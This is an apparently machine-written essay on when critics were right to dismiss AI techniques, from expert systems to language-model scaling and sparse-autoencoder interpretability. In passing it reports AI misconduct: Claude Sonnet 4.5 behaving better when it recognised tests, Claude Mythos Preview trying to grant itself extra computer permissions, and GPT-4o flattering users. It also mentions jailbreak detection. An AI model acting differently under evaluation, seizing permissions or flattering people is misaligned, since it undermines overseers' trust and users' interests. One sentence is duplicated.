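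Selling the shells turned out to be a poor business because gathering the rules was most of the work. Long lists of rules were also expensive to maintain because any two rules could conflict. A system with 100 rules has 4,950 pairs to consider, and one with 1,000 has 499,500. Outside their speciality the systems gave unreliable answers, and they couldn't learn when the world changed. Some systems did their job well but weren't much use. Diagnosis, for example, is a small part of what a doctor does. Cheaper general-purpose computers soon overtook the special workstations.

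This would have been hard to predict from the successes of 1985 alone. Each new system was evidence that the technique worked in one more narrow field, but hardly any evidence about how much work it would take to cover many fields or keep up with change. Success in one field also did little to reduce the work of building the next system, since somebody had to interview a new set of experts. Language models differ in this respect, because one training run improves a model in many subjects at once.

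Senator searched conference titles to follow the decline. At the main American AI conference, the term "expert system" had disappeared from titles by about 1989. That year the organisers started a separate conference for AI systems already in use, with these results:

| Year | Papers on systems in use | "Expert" in title | "Knowledge" in title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 1990 | 22 | 7 | 3 |
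| 1991 | 21 | 8 | 4 |
| 1992 | 19 | 1 | 7 |
| 1993 | 16 | 5 | 6 |
| 1994 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| 1995 | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| 1996 | 18 | 4 | 1 |

If no title contained both words, their combined share rose from 40% in 1989 to 69% in 1993, by which time researchers had already lost interest, and then fell. The numbers are small, but they suggest that companies kept putting these systems to use for years after the technique had gone out of fashion.

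Database programs such as Oracle's took over the rule processing that expert systems had done, and it became an ordinary part of business software. Expert systems therefore did not lead to a machine with broad expertise, but they had modest success in applying a company's rules to its orders. The field of AI as a whole suffered more. Attendance at AI conferences fully recovered only in the early 2010s, according to Communications of the ACM.

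Minsky was too pessimistic about neural networks but far too optimistic about AI in general. Carlini quotes him as predicting in the 1970s that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away.

### Four walls for language models

The recent predictions need more careful reading, because the headlines were often bolder than the text.

In March 2022, Marcus published an essay in Nautilus titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" (deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers). In the text he wrote, more cautiously, that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and perhaps approaching diminishing returns. He had some evidence, because researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere had tested models larger than GPT-3 and found that extra size had begun to help less on some measures, including truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.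 He also noted that scaling laws are only observations, like Moore's law, and that predicting words well is not the same as understanding them.

GPT-4 came out a year later. Marcus later described it as vastly better than GPT-3, so his warning was wrong about the near future, or at least early. He told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence. The essay does argue that, and GPT-4 didn't settle the question. But it also makes the claim about diminishing returns, which is easier to test and held up less well.

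Marcus had already written in his 2018 paper *Deep Learning* that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", and had cited a similar warning he gave in 2012.

In April 2024, two years after his Nautilus essay, Marcus wrote in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* that the wall he had warned about "may finally be approaching". He plotted scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and found large jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but little improvement in the 13 months since. He acknowledged that scores near 100% have little room to rise, so he also looked at a word puzzle in *The New York Times*, on which models were still far below good human players, and found the same pattern. Five to seven models had reached GPT-4's level, and none was clearly ahead.

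Marcus described those 13 months well, given how long GPT-4 led Epoch's index. But the leading score then rose from about 126 points at the end of February to about 143 in December, when the full version of o1 came out, so he was wrong to suspect that the pause meant progress was coming to an end. The pause was also weak evidence about scaling, since the newer models were probably not much larger than GPT-4.

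The next warning came from inside the companies in November 2024. Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?* collects the reports. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, improved on its predecessors, but by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointment at Google and delays at Anthropic.

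These reports were accurate. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and said in its own report that the model was not at the frontier. Carlini recalls people saying around this time that nothing better than GPT-4 would appear, and notes that reasoning models soon proved them wrong. The Information had not reported this, though, and the better critics were more careful. Understanding AI guessed in December 2023 that returns to scaling up conventional language models were diminishing, and that further progress might need significant changes to help models reason about abstract concepts. This is close to what happened once reasoning models arrived.

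The same author predicted that in 2025 companies would continue to be disappointed as they scaled up transformer-based models. This forecast is harder to score. It was right about pretraining, but reasoning models are also transformers, and scaling up their reinforcement learning went well.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, disappointed people who had expected another jump like the one to GPT-4. Senator, writing soon afterwards, reasonably observes that people had become more sceptical about reaching general intelligence by scaling up current techniques. But GPT-5 was a poor test of scaling, because OpenAI had used less computing to train it than GPT-4.5. By June 2026 the top score on Epoch's index was 12 points above GPT-5's, so progress had continued at about its usual pace.

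In these four cases, the critics were better at judging one model or one ingredient than at predicting what the whole field would do next. The same is true of the people who dismissed neural networks in 2008.

### What the critics got right

Marcus's complaints about reliability have held up better than his predictions that progress in deep learning would stall. In 2022 he gave the example of a story in which someone pours a little grape juice into cranberry juice and drinks it, which GPT-3 continued with "You are now dead." He argued that techniques like this suit tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as tagging photos, but not tasks where a single error can kill. In 2024 he went back over his list of problems and found that made-up facts and silly errors persisted.

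Later models make fewer such mistakes, but even Claude Opus 4.6, with its 12-hour horizon, failed a few very easy tasks. People have put the models to work despite these errors, often on jobs where a person or program can check the result. Marcus's 2024 conclusion, that language models might never be "ready for prime time" if the errors persisted, hasn't held up.

Optimists have sometimes been wrong because they ignored reliability. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. Marcus noted in 2022 that deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist. Gwern Branwen, a committed believer in scaling, agreed with Marcus about self-driving cars. Branwen's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* predicted in 2022 that language and video models would advance quickly while driving made no major progress, because cars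 need extreme reliability.

Carlini had dismissed language models as toys, and he found out how wrong he had been by reviewing his old talks. When Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM learned to explain jokes, he thought this was cute and wanted to be told when it could do something useful. He eventually changed his mind because he had started to rely on language models in his own work. He now advises sceptics to write down in advance a specific thing they think language models will never do, and to admit they were wrong if one does it. He had done this himself, so he can be definite about his mistake.

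### Why these cases give no base rate

Critics wrote off neural networks twice and were wrong both times, and they predicted four limits on language models that didn't appear. A count of these cases is worthless as evidence that critics of learning techniques are usually wrong, mainly because it depends on which cases people remember.

Survivorship bias can make dismissed techniques seem more likely to revive than they are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that critics dismissed 100 techniques and 10 later revived. A revival makes a good story, so historians might remember 9 of those 10 but only 5 of the other 90. Of the 14 techniques remembered, 9 revived, or 64%, compared with 10% of all those dismissed.

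A sceptic would have been right about many techniques that are now forgotten, but hardly anyone cites these cases. When Gwern Branwen reread his old notes on machine-learning papers, he found many complicated methods that he had never heard of again after their first small success. Whole subfields had disappeared. Researchers had spent years on programs for rewriting text in a different style, until general language models did this routinely. Others had used a great deal of computing to search automatically for better network designs, when training a larger standard network would have been more useful.

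Hindsight also changes how people judge the verdicts they do remember. According to Branwen, the consensus in May 2020 was that the GPT-3 paper was disappointing. Six months later it had won a prize, and researchers were saying they had expected the result all along. By 2022 people found it too obvious to be interesting. Branwen is hardly neutral about GPT-3, but those researchers would have been unreliable sources in 2022 on what they had believed in 2020.

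Whether a verdict looks right also depends on when it is judged. Minsky and Papert's pessimism about neural networks would have looked right in 1980, wrong in 1995, when neural networks were reading cheques, right again in 2008 and badly wrong after 2012. Nobody has shown that now is the right time to judge a verdict on language models.

The cases are also not independent. Marcus repeated one opinion in his warnings of 2012, 2018, 2022 and 2024, so they don't count as four separate tests of critics in general. He also hedged the last three with "may". If "may" means a 30% chance, for example, three independent warnings would all fail about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 34%), even if 30% was the right probability for each.

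If "may" means, say, a 30% chance, three independent warnings would all fail to come true about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 34%), even if 30% was the right estimate for each.

### A fairer sample

In a fair test, the choice of techniques would not depend on how they turned out. A historian could list every learning technique that appeared in at least ten papers at the main conferences of a past year, such as 2010. The list would include neural networks and support vector machines, but also many methods that few people now remember. The historian would then collect both hopeful and gloomy claims from that time about each technique's prospects, and keep those that named a goal and a date. Graders who didn't know who had made the claims would check them all after the same number of years.

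Even then, 100 techniques wouldn't be 100 independent trials. The graphics chips that revived neural networks also helped displace many of their rivals, so many of the outcomes shared a cause.

Senator's title counts are a step in this direction, because he counted every paper in a given year and not only the memorable ones. But titles are a crude guide to what researchers are doing, and counting them would wrongly suggest that some techniques had been abandoned. At the 1982 conference, 23 papers described applications, but only four had "expert" in the title. Senator also notes that researchers avoid unfashionable words when money is short, and a technique that has become a standard part of other software drops out of the titles even though people use it every day.

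In *The Missing Interdiscipline*, Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog argue that the history of machine learning could be practically useful to people in the field, but that historians and practitioners haven't yet made it so.

Branwen's 2022 essay meets some of the requirements. He published a long list of predictions about many techniques and later marked how they turned out, including the embarrassing ones. He had expected large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to powerful models, and the release of ChatGPT proved him wrong within months. By his own grading, he was largely right that neural networks would catch up with older methods on data in tables.

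One of his cases, his high hopes for a successor to Gato, has no grade. Gato was a DeepMind model that could play games, hold a conversation and control a robot arm. After ChatGPT appeared, Google merged its two AI laboratories and put DeepMind to work on a competing language model, which ended the Gato research. The technique had not failed, so a fair sample would need a separate category for such cases.

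## When is it reasonable to abandon a young technique?

Google dropped the Gato research although nobody had shown that the technique had failed. Researchers also spend years on techniques that they expect to fail. Both can be sensible, because a prediction that a technique will fail should depend only on evidence about the technique, while the decision to stop working on it also depends on what success would be worth, how much time and money the work takes, and what else the same people could be doing.

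### When a 10% chance is good enough

Suppose a young technique has a 10% chance of reaching its goal, the attempt costs $1 million, and success would be worth $30 million. The attempt returns $3 million on average, so a funder who is 90% sure it will fail should still pay for it. Any chance of success above 1 in 30 would justify the cost.

Now suppose a rival technique could reach the same goal for the same price, with a 40% chance. A funder with only $1 million should choose the rival, which returns $12 million on average. A funder with $2 million could back both, but reaching the goal twice is worth no more than reaching it once, so the young technique only matters if the rival fails. If the two succeed or fail independently, the sums look like this:

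| Rival's chance of success | Chance that only the young technique succeeds | Average value it adds | Worth $1 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 10% | $3.0 million | Yes |
| 40% | 6% | $1.8 million | Yes |
| 80% | 2% | $0.6 million | No |

The young technique's chance of success is 10% in every row of the table, so a funder can be right to drop it without learning anything bad about it. But real techniques are rarely independent. If both techniques rely on the same doubtful assumption, they will tend to fail together, which makes the young one a poorer backup than it appears in the table.

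### Lakatos, Feyerabend, Laudan and Kitcher

Philosophers of science have argued about when to abandon a theory. In 1970 Imre Lakatos described a research programme as a core of assumptions that its supporters won't give up, surrounded by secondary assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. He called a programme progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return around the end of 1758, and it did. A programme is degenerating if each adjustment only explains away known results. The equivalent test for a technique is whether people who fix a fault can predict what the improved version will be able to do.

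Paul Feyerabend objected that this standard has no practical force without a time limit. If a degenerating programme can recover, its supporters can always ask for a few more years. Lakatos knew that recoveries happen. In 1815 the chemist William Prout suggested that all atoms are built from hydrogen, which implied that every atomic weight should be a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's atomic weight, about 35.5, seemed to refute him until the 20th century, when chemists learned that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom with weights near 35 and 37. Lakatos replied to Feyerabend that people may stay with a degenerating programme if they are honest about how badly it is doing, but that journals and funders may turn them away.

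In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. He thought people should accept the theory that has solved the most problems so far, but may pursue one that is currently solving problems faster. A chemist could therefore accept the old theory while working only on the new one. Laudan's rule favours young techniques, perhaps too much, because techniques that start from nothing improve quickly at first.

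Philip Kitcher asked in 1990 how a whole field should divide its work. Suppose ten researchers can choose between the rival above, with its 40% chance, and the young technique, with its 10%. Suppose one researcher gives a technique half of its full chance, and each additional one adds half of what is still missing. If all ten work on the rival, the field has a 40% chance of reaching the goal. If six work on the rival and four on the young technique, the chance is 45%, the highest for any split. Moving those four researchers lowers the rival's chance by less than one percentage point and raises the young technique's from zero to about 9%.

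If each researcher joined the technique most likely to succeed, all ten would choose the rival. Kitcher pointed out that ambition can help by giving researchers a reason to work on the less popular technique. Suppose the researchers on a successful technique share the credit equally. Allowing for the chance of failure, each of ten researchers on the rival can expect 4% of the credit on average, while a lone researcher on the young technique can expect 5%. One researcher therefore has a reason to switch, but a second doesn't, so the field ends up with one researcher on the young technique when four would be best.

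### What sparse autoencoders do

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from the computations inside it. Sparse autoencoders went from the field's favourite technique to an unfashionable one in about two years.

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the list has 2,304 numbers. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents far more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own direction, a particular mixture of all the numbers. These mixtures overlap, but the overlap causes little confusion if only a few concepts are present at once.

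A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the mixing. Its encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder then multiplies each entry of z by a learned direction and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

The first term is large when the reconstruction is poor, the second is large when many entries are in use, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each entry, or feature, and try to say what it stands for. The formula doesn't measure meaning, but researchers hope that the code that reconstructs well with the fewest entries will use the model's own concepts.

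Two groups made sparse autoencoders popular in 2023, one led by Hoagy Cunningham and the other by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic. Both worked on small models, and Bricken's group found features for things like DNA sequences and legal language. In 2024 Anthropic applied the technique to Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized commercial model, and briefly released a version that constantly brought up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had amplified the feature for it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in a progress update that its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to understand them better.

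### Google DeepMind's test

In March 2025 the same team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had looked for a practical task on which the technique should have an advantage, and chose detecting harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B. The simple alternative was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations whose weights are fitted to labelled examples, much like Rosenblatt's perceptron.

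The researchers expected the linear probe to do better on familiar kinds of request, because it can use every number in the activations. They expected a probe limited to a few meaningful features to do better on unfamiliar requests, because it would be less likely to rely on coincidences. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other collections. The test set included new jailbreaks (wording that tricks a model into complying) and new harmless tasks involving alarming text, such as putting a harmful request into capital letters.

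A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar requests and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single feature of the autoencoder could fit even the training examples. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar requests, where it was expected to do better. Giving the autoencoders extra training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

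Linear probes fitted to the autoencoder's reconstructions lost only about 0.002 on familiar requests but 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones, so the autoencoder was discarding information that the task needed.

The comparison was slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues had learned from one autoencoder feature that only the harmless examples contained questions, and fixing such flaws in the data presumably helped the linear probe too. They also became unsure whether even a perfect autoencoder should have won, since harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.

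Smith and colleagues said this result alone would not have changed their plans, but other groups had also had disappointing results using sparse autoencoders to steer models or make them forget things. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried them on difficult classification problems, including ones with few or mislabelled examples, and found that adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent benefit. They had wanted the autoencoders to win, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they describe being misled several times by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong baseline. Smith and colleagues argued that if the technique were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find a task where it helps.

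### Should the whole field have stopped?

Two months later, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott applied the same argument to mechanistic interpretability as a whole. Their essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) lists a decade of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. One method produced maps of the parts of an image that a model was supposedly using, but the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, but those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

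Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that the goal may be impossible. A leading model takes up terabytes, and if a paragraph could explain it, developers could presumably have built something far smaller. This is a good argument against expecting a short and complete explanation, but a weaker one against partial explanations, since a doctor can find a broken bone without a complete theory of the patient. They conclude that the field should get fewer resources and that people planning for AI safety should assume it won't succeed. They would rather start from patterns across many neurons, an approach Hendrycks helped develop.

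In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts (2025) says he is wary of dismissing anything outright because he has seen neural networks, language generation and reinforcement learning all go from unfashionable to central. These examples suffer from survivorship bias, because he chose fields that had recovered. His better argument is that people who prefer to wait and see should hope that somebody else bets on the research, which is Kitcher's point about dividing work among different approaches.

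Potts loves the field, but he also concedes that, as far as the public knows, interpretability played no part in finding or fixing the problem when OpenAI had to correct a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users absurdly in 2025. If his livelihood depended on judging whether a model was safe, he would rely on large-scale behavioural testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for the long term.

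### Pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's team later changed how it chose its projects. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, the team's leader, Neel Nanda, says he learned little in the first half of 2024 because the team was improving a reconstruction score without knowing what a better score would let anyone do. The team learned more once it tried to put sparse autoencoders to use. They were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but they did worse than simple methods whenever researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

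Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* illustrates its approach with work from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's tests, partly because it could tell that they were tests. Researchers compared its activations on two prompts, one that suggested a test and one that didn't, and subtracted the difference while the model worked. Misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, despite years of work on them.

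Nanda's team at Google DeepMind now gives exploratory work about two weeks, then looks for a concrete task that would show whether the idea is any good, and moves on if it can't find one. This is one answer to Feyerabend, since a team can choose a time limit before it becomes attached to an idea, even though logic doesn't supply one. Two weeks would be far too short for judging a whole field. Google DeepMind still describes the old ambition of fully reverse-engineering a model as "one bet among several". Nanda has become more pessimistic about it, and the podcast host Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

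### Where the technique stands in late 2026

Evidence published since the pivot has made the early success look less impressive. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features to count how many an autoencoder found. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four designs they tested reconstructed the data fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variance. But three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth found 43%.

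They then trained autoencoders on real models while holding some parts at or near their random starting values. These handicapped versions did almost as well as normal ones on standard tests:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions written by an AI model fit the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

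The features may still be real, but good scores on these tests are weak evidence that they are.

Researchers haven't abandoned the technique. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and reaches nearly the same view as Nanda. It advises anyone who already knows what to detect to start with an ordinary probe, and finds sparse autoencoders more attractive when a reusable list of features would help with discovery or with many different questions. In one comparison it discusses, a simple method for making a model answer in a chosen language scored 84.5, against 42.3 for a version based on an autoencoder. The two methods were applied at different layers, which may explain some of the gap. Researchers also still disagree about steering. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) mentions a paper whose title claims that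 sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls sparse autoencoders valuable for studying safety problems in the company's models but unwieldy, because even a short conversation can activate thousands of features. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes how Anthropic used one to examine cases in which Claude Mythos Preview tried to give itself extra permissions on a computer. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active at the time. When researchers suppressed them, the model became more aggressive, apparently because those concepts had been restraining it. Few people would have guessed this, so it is a good example of what the technique can contribute.

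Only some newer results depend on sparse autoencoders. Anthropic uses their features to build attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how one internal step leads to another. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that turns activations into ordinary sentences and then tries to recover the activations from the sentences. Like a sparse autoencoder, it is tested by reconstruction, but it uses text instead of a list of features. The "Jacobian lens", the method behind *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculates how small changes in the activations affect the model's tendency to say a particular word. Neither of these two methods needs a sparse autoencoder, according to Astral Codex Ten's explanation of them. The field therefore had other methods to use, and the decline of sparse autoencoders did it less harm than Hendrycks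 and Hiscott's argument suggests.

### One team's reasons and a whole field's

Google DeepMind's team had good reasons to stop working on the technique. It had a limited number of people, it thought they could do more elsewhere, and it knew that others would continue the work. The last reason matters most because it can't apply to every team. If every team left because it expected the others to stay, nobody would notice if the technique started to work.

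Smith and colleagues wrote that too many people were probably working on sparse autoencoders, but they denied that nobody should. They also named what might bring them back to the technique, such as significant progress on its main faults. Readers don't always remember such qualifications. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga writes that people now tell him the technique doesn't work, which he considers an overcorrection. He attributes much of the original boom to Nanda's charisma and the many excitable young people Nanda was mentoring. When someone that influential changes direction for reasons that are sensible for one team, much of the field can follow.

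Yann LeCun's advice to academics also mixes a judgement about a technique with a judgement about who should work on it. In May 2024 he told students who wanted to build the next generation of AI not to work on language models. He thinks language models can't reach human-like intelligence, but he also said that the work was in the hands of large companies and that students had nothing to add. The second reason would apply even if language models were certain to succeed, so anyone who cites his advice as evidence of a dead end is including an argument about the cost of research that doesn't bear on the technique's limits.

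The argument about cost applies best to building the models. Studying them can take little compute. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their autoencoders on a single chip in about 12 hours. LeCun's advice would also be bad for the field if everyone took it, but that is unlikely while companies pay people so well to do the opposite.

### Three signs that it is time to stop

The sign Google DeepMind's team relied on most was failure to beat simple baselines. Sparse autoencoders clearly fail this test when researchers already know the concept they are looking for. The evidence on discovery is mixed. Researchers at both Google and Anthropic have found surprises with sparse autoencoders, but Kantamneni and colleagues could find flaws in datasets about as well with simpler methods. Anyone who needs a detector now is better off using the baseline. Losing to a baseline is a less reliable guide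 to a technique's distant future, since neural networks also lost to simpler methods for years before 2012. It is more worrying when researchers have put far more work into the technique than into the method that beats it, as happened with Sonnet 4.5.

Lakatos's sign is a series of fixes that lead to no new predictions. Much of the work in 2024 was like this. Researchers found better ways to keep most entries at zero, and each improved the reconstruction, but nobody could say what the improvement would make possible. The most important prediction, that probes using a few features would handle unfamiliar requests better, was mostly wrong. The Matryoshka autoencoder is a partial exception. Its inventors wanted to address a known fault called absorption, in which a narrow feature replaces a broader one on some inputs. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might not activate on "short"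 because "short" has its own feature. Smith and colleagues thought the new design had made substantial progress on this, but it was one of the three designs that found only 7–9% of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' test.

The most serious sign against a young technique is a known obstacle that nobody has proposed a way around. For sparse autoencoders, the obstacle is that nobody can check whether a list of features is right, because nobody knows a model's true concepts or even whether it has a definite set of them. According to agarriga, Lee Sharkey's group abandoned the technique because of its members' views about the nature of these concepts, and began decomposing a model's parameters instead of its activations. Others have kept working on sparse autoencoders and proposed repairs. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe versions that look for flat or curved regions instead of single directions,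 and versions that track how features change through a text.

None of these has yet produced a list that anyone can show to be complete, so a team that wants a full inventory of a model's concepts has good reason to stop. This problem matters much less to a team that only wants ideas to check by other means, because a misleading feature will waste some of its time and then fail the check.
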